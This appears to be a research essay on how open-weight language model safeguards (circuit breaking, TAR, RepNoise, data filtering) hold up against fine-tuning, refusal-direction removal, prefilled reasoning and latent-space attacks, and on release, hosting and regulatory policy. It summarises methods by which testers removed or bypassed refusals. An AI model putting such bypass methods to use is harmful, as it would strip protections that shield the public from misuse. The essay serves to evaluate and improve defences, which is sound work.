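Prompts, embedding attacks and latent-space attacks all steer activations through fixed weights, so LAT and circuit breaking should help against all of them. LAT makes the model safer at weights W for many values of δ, but fine-tuning moves the weights to W + Δ, where that safety is not guaranteed. The defence is also a fairly small change to the weights. Circuit breaking adds its change with LoRA, and a further small change can cancel it.

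The results in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation. The team applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to a model they had trained themselves. The defended versions resisted latent-space attacks fairly well, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid both defences.

*TamperBench* tested five defended Llama 3 models, including one with circuit breaking, one with LAT and one with CRL, a refinement of circuit breaking. CRL gave some protection against accidental damage, reducing the average harm score after fine-tuning on harmless text from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attacks, the CRL model's average score was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

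### Training against simulated fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to rehearse the attack itself. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues. At each stage of training, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The loss is roughly

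L(W) = average of H(attack(W)) + λR(W),

where the average is over a set of simulated attacks, H measures harm after an attack, R measures damage to ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much that damage counts. When the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, TAR begins with a form of unlearning that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random vectors.

Tamirisa's group reported that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks, and called it the first method shown to be robust under testing of that kind. But in the biology tests, 20 of the attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. The main result was also an average over all 28 attacks, although an attacker needs only one that works. The original paper also found that a LoRA attack largely broke the defence.

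Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the attacks using the original code and a TAR model its developers had published, running each attack five times with different random choices. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, which is what guessing would give. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs. But for all three attacks, the highest of the five scores was above 60%, close to Llama 3's score before any defence, so an attacker could beat TAR by running the same attack again.

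The researchers also found why some attacks had failed. The first few training steps on a TAR model produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. Common techniques for keeping training stable removed most of this effect. TAR had made fine-tuning unstable, which hinders careless attackers much more than patient ones.

The model had also kept the hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues recovered most of it by fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. With an earlier version of the TAR model, they didn't need any training. That version scored no better than random guessing in the benchmark's standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read its full answers. The later version fixed this, but as a side effect it responded badly to harmless biology questions.

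RepNoise, a related defence that pushes the activations for harmful text towards noise, did no better. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. When the researchers who re-tested it repeated the attack with the training examples shuffled, the worst runs in some settings produced models almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2. In another test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

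*TamperBench* found that, before any attack, the published TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of the drop came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. TAR lowered the worst harm score after tampering from 0.88 to 0.76, but part of that improvement may have come from the model giving poorer answers, which StrongREJECT also marks down. These tests measured refusals, for which TAR's developers had claimed only a marginal benefit. Their main claim concerned hazardous knowledge.

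*TamperBench* also built seven defences itself, including TAR, and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. None resisted all the attacks while preserving the models' ability. Four defences left the average harm score on the two chat models within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09 and still left average harm at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

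Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers tried a much shorter fine-tuning run on mostly harmless data. They also searched for the best settings for two defences. The table shows the harm scores after this weaker attack for the cases that improved most.

| Defence and model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster on the Llama 3 base model | 0.56 | 0.41 |
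| A version of TAR on the Llama 3 chat model | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82 under a full-strength LoRA attack. The gains offer little against someone trying to break the safeguard, but they could still matter to a company that fine-tunes a model on data that happens to contain a few bad examples.

Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't carry over to other attacks either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that removing the refusal direction or supplying the start of a compliant answer could get past TAR and a similar defence without fine-tuning, though TAR was more resistant. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also criticises testing open models mainly against harmful fine-tuning, since a user with a private copy can manipulate prompts or activations using far fewer resources.

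### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to prevent a model from learning hazardous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific and instructional text.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed all of these documents. A weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which cleared about half of them. Even with the classifier, filtering used less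 than 1% as much computation as training.

The group also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio would score 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than the one with circuit breaking, so some knowledge or skill at guessing remained. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

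The researchers then attacked the models in several ways.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-space, multiple choice | Weak | Stronger, especially with LAT |
| Latent-space, answers rated separately | Strong | Weaker |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No knowledge regained | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Fails much sooner |
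| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and supplying a passage | Fails | Fails |

The fine-tuning result matters most. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much training on hazardous material as defences added to a finished model. The latent-space attack did well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model wasn't given the options, so the group suspect that it taught the model general tricks for picking answers.

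To test the effect of supplied passages, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the abstract with each question. Filtering can't help here, because the model can find the answer in the abstract. Circuit breaking did help, and combining it with filtering also improved resistance to latent-space attacks and to prompts that contained worked examples. But the combination failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the passage supplies the knowledge that filtering kept out.

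That failure is less serious if the attacker has to find the passage, because anyone who can find it can also read it. A model may still help a novice understand a technical paper, and a more capable model would help more.

The group also tried teaching the model false biology by adding rewritten papers to the final stage of training. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false papers made them more familiar with the test's vocabulary.

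### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Ten examples can undo refusal training because the model already has the answers, and one change in its behaviour works for almost every request. Facts don't generalise this way. A model that learns how one virus spreads doesn't automatically learn how another does, so the attacker has to find and supply each missing fact, or enough related ones for the model to work it out. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text can't supply those facts, so researchers can use it to test whether a model lacks the knowledge or only suppresses it. If the knowledge comes back, the model still had it. TAR failed this test, and the filtered models passed it.

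Filtering training data is less useful against behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on text with toxic and generally harmful content filtered out did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model needs no rare facts to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. The group therefore suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies.

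Even for knowledge, the protection is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning are about 1/1,800 of the model's training text. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates about $50 for one full run. The original experiment included four runs, which may explain the difference.

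Both estimates leave out the cost of the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover chemistry and hacking, cost more than $200,000 to make. They think a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the relatively harmless papers in their experiment. Filtering may stop a novice with a rented processor, but a well-funded group with its own biologists could get past it.

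### Larger models and later studies

Several groups tested filtering again in 2026. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method hid individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about 1/30.

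Undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading unlearning method. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller gap than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford also found that, after a little refusal training, the model trained with the word-level filter refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained with the document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

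In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents. They also used some of the removed documents in occasional training steps that raised the model's loss on medical text, to make it worse at predicting such text. The table gives the millions of tokens of medical papers that each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
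|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Unlearning after filtering | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Hiding words and phrases | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents plus DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

The twentyfold improvement at the larger size is encouraging, especially since the model lost little general ability. But two million tokens is still a small dataset, and plain filtering failed at 100,000. This doesn't contradict the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the tests are so different. Predicting medical papers as well as a small, briefly trained model does is much easier than answering questions on specialised biology, and a model can get partway there by learning the papers' style. The number of tokens a filter withstands therefore depends heavily on the subject and the test.

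Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that work with proteins instead of words. Such models can help design new biological molecules, and developers usually publish the weights. The group trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and hardly affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre processor and cost $47 to $79.

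In all the studies, filtering removed more ability, relative to an unfiltered model, as models got larger. Filtering also became harder to undo with size for the protein models and for DETER, but plain document filtering became slightly easier to undo in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective as models grow, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses. None of these groups trained a model with more than 7 billion parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. Some large developers filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

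### Skills that grow out of general ability

Filtering training data suits biology because much of the danger lies in particular facts. Hacking depends more on reading code, working out what a program will do and trying again after a failure, and a model learns these skills from ordinary software. A developer could leave out malware and accounts of past attacks, but removing everything that teaches the skills would ruin the model as a programming tool.

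There appears to be no published test of whether filtering makes a capable model worse at hacking. The closest is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which compared filtering with a method that stores specialised knowledge in separate modules that a developer can delete before release. Both methods made models of up to 5 billion parameters worse at predicting text on the removed subjects, which included cybersecurity, and the effect grew with model size. But the cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, and the models still trained on a large collection of ordinary code. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can make a model less familiar with the security literature, but it doesn't show that the model would be worse at finding a flaw in a browser.

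Some indirect evidence suggests that hacking is the harder case. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) adapted a small Qwen3 model so they could turn down selected parts of its weights. They searched for settings that suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity on half of the test questions, then tried those settings on the other half. The suppression shrank by at least half for biology and chemistry, and for cybersecurity it disappeared and slightly reversed. This is only a hint that cybersecurity knowledge is harder to separate from other knowledge, because the study used one small model and a multiple-choice test, and nobody filtered the model's training data.

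Leaving viral proteins out of the protein models' training data hurt their predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than their predictions of how mutations affect a protein's stability. Maiwald and colleagues think this is because what the models learned from other proteins transfers better to some tasks than to others. Stability presumably follows much the same physical rules in every protein, while fitness depends on what a particular virus does. Finding a security flaw seems closer to the stability task, because many programs fail for the same reasons.

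OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous supports the same conclusion, because the model's hacking ability was limited mostly by general weaknesses. A developer that fixes those weaknesses to improve ordinary programming will probably also make the model better at hacking, no matter what it filters out of the training data.

Developers have some control over deliberate practice, and a cautious one could skip hacking exercises like those Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. Filtering training text is less promising, because a hacking agent can usually search the web as it works. It could find a missing account of an old attack in seconds, and the filtered biology models could easily use a passage when it was included in the prompt.

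## How defensive effort should be divided

Anyone who pays to defend a model has a limited budget, and the evidence about which attacks people use should affect how they spend it. One argument about this runs as follows:

1. Defensive effort should follow the cheapest attack open to likely attackers.
2. For an open model, that means changing the weights or downloading a copy that someone else has changed.
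3. Present defences don't reliably stop either.
4. Effort should therefore move towards deciding what to release and protecting possible victims.

The argument is mostly sound, but it leaves out several things that change where the money should go.

### Following the cheapest attack

If one method is blocked, an attacker will try the next easiest. Blocking a method therefore helps only to the extent that the alternative is harder, and for an open model the difference can be very small. If Z.ai had made GLM-5.3's weights impossible to alter, people running it on their own hardware could still have written the start of the model's reasoning themselves. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, that worked almost as often as editing the weights. Lying to the model about the purpose of an attack usually worked too and cost nothing, so changing the weights isn't always the cheapest method.

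An attack's price is also a poor guide to the harm it could do. A cheap method may attract thousands of people who want phishing emails, while an expensive one may attract a few who want to make a pathogen. Defensive spending should go where each dollar prevents the most expected harm, so a popular attack that nothing can stop may deserve less money than a rarer one that a simple filter would catch.

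For the largest models, an attacker's cheapest option is probably an altered copy on someone else's computers. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to the German news site KIberblick (2026). Few people have that much at home. But three days after the weights came out, a startup launched a version without the refusals and marketed it for offensive hacking and security testing, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported. The company says this version still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

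A commercial service of this kind makes misuse easier, but unlike a downloaded file, it has an operator who could keep records, screen customers or answer a court order. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, complained that American companies were selling dangerous functions without oversight.

### Funding defences because they are weak

The claim with the most evidence is that present defences fail. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that current techniques resist at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that curating the training data improves resistance about tenfold. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data resisted far more steps, so the lower estimate presumably describes defences added to finished models.

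This weakness could be a reason to spend more on filtering. Researchers have tested it only on fairly small models, so they could learn a lot from the next experiments. A developer also pays for a filter only once, and every copy of the model keeps the benefit. Other developers can use the method too if its inventors publish it.

But a neglected problem deserves funding only if the funding is likely to help. Filtering training data has shown some promise for biology, while defences added after training have repeatedly failed independent tests, and neither looks promising against hacking. Larger filtering experiments and independent attempts to break new defences are more likely to be worth funding. Until this work produces a reliable defence, a developer should decide whether to publish a model on the assumption that someone will remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

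### Stress tests

Embedding and latent-space attacks are probably rare outside laboratories, but they are still useful as tests, for the same reason that engineers design buildings to carry more than the expected load. Generalized adversarial testing applies this idea to models by letting the tester alter their activations or weights.

Anyone can tamper with an open model from the day it is released, so a developer who tests only prompts hasn't covered the conditions it should expect. Meta did roughly this with Llama 2, which it tested mainly with text although it planned to publish the weights.

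Customers can't tamper with a closed model. Requiring every model to survive fine-tuning wouldn't help a regulator distinguish safer models from riskier ones, because nearly all would fail. Embedding and latent-space attacks would make a better test, since they predicted the success of prompt attacks better than fine-tuning did in the experiments by Che and colleagues.

The comparison with buildings is limited because engineers measure the expected load and the breaking load in the same units, whereas nobody knows how many hostile prompts correspond to one step of fine-tuning. A required test would also become less informative once developers trained their models to pass it, since a model can resist latent-space attacks and still be easy to fine-tune.

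These tests need little computing compared with training a model, so a developer can run them without giving up much else. Building elaborate defences against embedding attacks would take more resources and makes little sense for an open model, whose weights anyone can change.

### Protecting possible victims

The failure of safeguards inside a model doesn't prove that other defenses work better, but for hacking there is some evidence that protecting the targets does. The UK's cyber agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

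In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious people. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep models away from attackers may divert money from better infrastructure.

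AISI found that open models lag closed ones by several months, which gives defenders some time. Security researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) say that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. But someone has to write each fix and every user has to install it. Small businesses and hospitals with old equipment may not install the fixes before open models catch up.

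The approach is also much less suited to other harms. A government can prepare for a new pathogen by improving detection and stockpiling vaccines, but this takes years. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image has no equivalent of a software update to protect them. For such harms, weak safeguards give developers more reason to be careful about what they release.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

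Z.ai wrote in its model card for GLM-5.3 that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the two weeks before it published the weights, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

The journalists Baptista and Chen describe those safeguards as systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and the results of Fasano's group suggest that two weeks of work hadn't made it robust. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed the model after release.

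The delay was also too short for much patching. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Defenders with Mythos Preview had a more useful head start of over four months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

Two weeks may be too short even for testing. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after its release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 20 days after the weights came out and more than two weeks after the altered commercial version did. Outside tests can't influence a developer's decision to publish once it has been made.

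OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and they can keep that rule for as long as they like. A developer that intends to publish its weights can only delay losing control over who uses the model. It could make the delay more useful by tying it to an event instead of a date. For example, it could wait until outside testers report, or until the makers of widely used software have had a chance to fix the flaws the model found.

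A developer that delays release may lose customers to another model, and the delay protects nobody if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Staged release therefore works best for a developer that is clearly ahead of other open models. GLM-5.3 was ahead in hacking, so Z.ai had more reason to wait than most developers and probably should have waited longer.

### Rules for hosting sites

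Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same account still offered other altered models, including another version of GLM-5.3, and that other accounts advertised theirs for the same purpose. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed only one.

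A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to apply, because removing refusals has many uses. The developer of one refusal-removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". If the site judges a model mainly by its description, the creator can upload the same weights with a more innocent-sounding description. Andrew Arditi, whose research established how to remove the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available.

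When one site bans files, users may also move them to another. After pressure from payment processors, the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, and users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Hosting rules can still reduce casual misuse. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that doing so is different from offering the altered models to everyone. The 10a Labs survey suggests that people who build on uncensored models care a lot about convenience. Removing an altered model from search results and one-command downloads would deter some of them, even if copies survived elsewhere.

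A site with few reviewers should start with altered copies of the most capable models. Most of the thousands of uncensored models are too small to help with a serious attack. Checking a new GLM-5.3 derivative within days would probably prevent more harm than removing hundreds of old models that run on laptops.

### What open models are worth

None of this shows that developers should stop publishing weights. The Business Software Alliance says open models reduce AI costs across industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Z.ai argues that smaller security teams and maintainers of free software need good defensive tools too. It claims its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offers to scan open-source projects for bugs.

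When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems, American models refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. *When guardrails go wrong* cites the breach as evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. That seems right for this incident, but a closed provider could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders a model with fewer restrictions.

*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that the greatest worry is future systems that could escape human control, and that open models reduce this danger by helping safety research and making the public more aware of AI. If the danger is large enough, even a small reduction could outweigh considerable harm from misuse. This conclusion depends heavily on how likely one thinks a loss of control is, and the people harmed by misuse today may not accept the tradeoff.

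Past alarms also give some reason for doubt. In July, US and UK government testers found that Kimi K3, another leading open model, couldn't run its own code on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. A month later, GLM-5.3 could do so in some of those tasks, which means the July result was reassuring only briefly. Even Nathan Lambert concedes in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model with Mythos-level hacking ability is a more complicated case than earlier scares.

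Commercial interests affect both sides of the debate over open models. Lawfare cites an anonymous source close to the Trump administration who claims that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, nobody openly leads the campaign against open weights, and the officials who distrust Chinese models have not gone as far as asking for a full ban.

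### What governments have proposed

The US government has so far placed tighter limits on closed models than on open ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). In August the government introduced voluntary pre-release safety checks that don't apply to open models. クラウド Watch (2026) calls this a strange place to draw the line in its headline, *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き*.

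Excluding open models is strange, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall afterwards. Including them would be a modest step, though Chinese developers might not join a voluntary American scheme. Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right points in the chain. For a model as large as GLM-5.3, one such point could be the companies that rent out data-centre processors. Checks there wouldn't affect small models that run on a laptop, and they would burden many honest customers.

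A US licensing scheme for weights would also face the constitutional question of whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any such scheme regardless. Rules elsewhere vary widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the EU, the US, China and the UK, found large differences in safety practices between developers and between jurisdictions. CFG, the think tank that published it, wants public bodies to regulate and also invest in resilience.

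### Choices for five actors

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Casper, Kamachee and colleagues study how separate mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. These groups control different things, so a single ranking of defences wouldn't suit all three.

| Actor | Attacks to plan for | Best use of extra effort | Main limit |
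|---|---|---|---|
| Open-model developers | Fine-tuning, direct edits and simple prompts | Test an altered copy before release, filter hazardous data, and delay or withhold the riskiest models | Can't recall the weights |
| Closed-model developers | Prompts, misuse of fine-tuning services and theft | Improve filters and account monitoring, secure the weights, and give defenders early access | Can't stop attackers from using open models |
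| Hosting sites | Redistribution of altered models | Review derivatives of the most capable models quickly and apply the rules consistently | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Companies running public models | Prompts and images that attackers prepare on an exact copy | Limit what the model can do with files and accounts, and repeat safety tests after fine-tuning | Attackers can practise unseen |
| Governments | Any attack that harms the public | Help vulnerable organisations patch, fund independent tests, and include open models in reviews | Little control over foreign developers |

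General advice to worry about changed weights doesn't apply to the fourth row, because a stranger's altered copy isn't the one answering the company's customers. The company should spend its money on guarding against attacks in the text and images it accepts, and on making sure that a successful attack can't empty a bank account.

### A budget before and after release

An example with invented numbers shows how publishing the weights changes the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose a developer has $10 million a year to reduce the harm attackers do with AI. Before it spends anything, the expected harm, in millions of dollars a year, is as follows.

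| Source of harm (invented figures) | Weights closed | Weights public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | 90 | 10 |
| Altered copies of its model | 0 | 110 |
| Other companies' models | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 130 |

The developer can buy two of three measures, which cost $5 million each. Filters and account monitoring prevent 60% of the harm done through its service. Tamper resistance prevents 10% of the harm done with altered copies. Help with patching prevents 25% of whatever harm remains from any source.

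With closed weights, filters and patching leave

(90 × 0.4 + 10) × 0.75 = 34.5,

so they prevent 65.5 of the original 100. The same calculation gives the other results.

| Measures bought | Harm prevented, weights closed | Harm prevented, weights public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and patching | 65.5 | 37.0 |
| Filters and tamper resistance | 54.0 | 17.0 |
| Tamper resistance and patching | 25.0 | 40.8 |

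Before release, the developer should put its effort into filters and patching. After release, it should continue patching but replace the filters with tamper resistance, because few attackers still use its service. The choice between filters and tamper resistance is close. After release, filters prevent 6 of the 130 units of harm, so tamper resistance is better only if it stops more than 6/110, or about 5.5%, of the harm from altered copies. Some of the defences that researchers have tested might not stop even that much against a determined attacker.

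Even with the best choice of defenses, publishing the weights raises the remaining harm from $34.5 million to about $89.3 million a year, so it would have to bring benefits worth about $55 million a year to make up for it. Some of those could come from defenders who use the open model themselves, but patching would have to prevent 71% of the harm, instead of 25%, for security benefits alone to offset the increase. With these numbers, the case for publishing would depend mostly on other benefits, such as cheaper software and better research.
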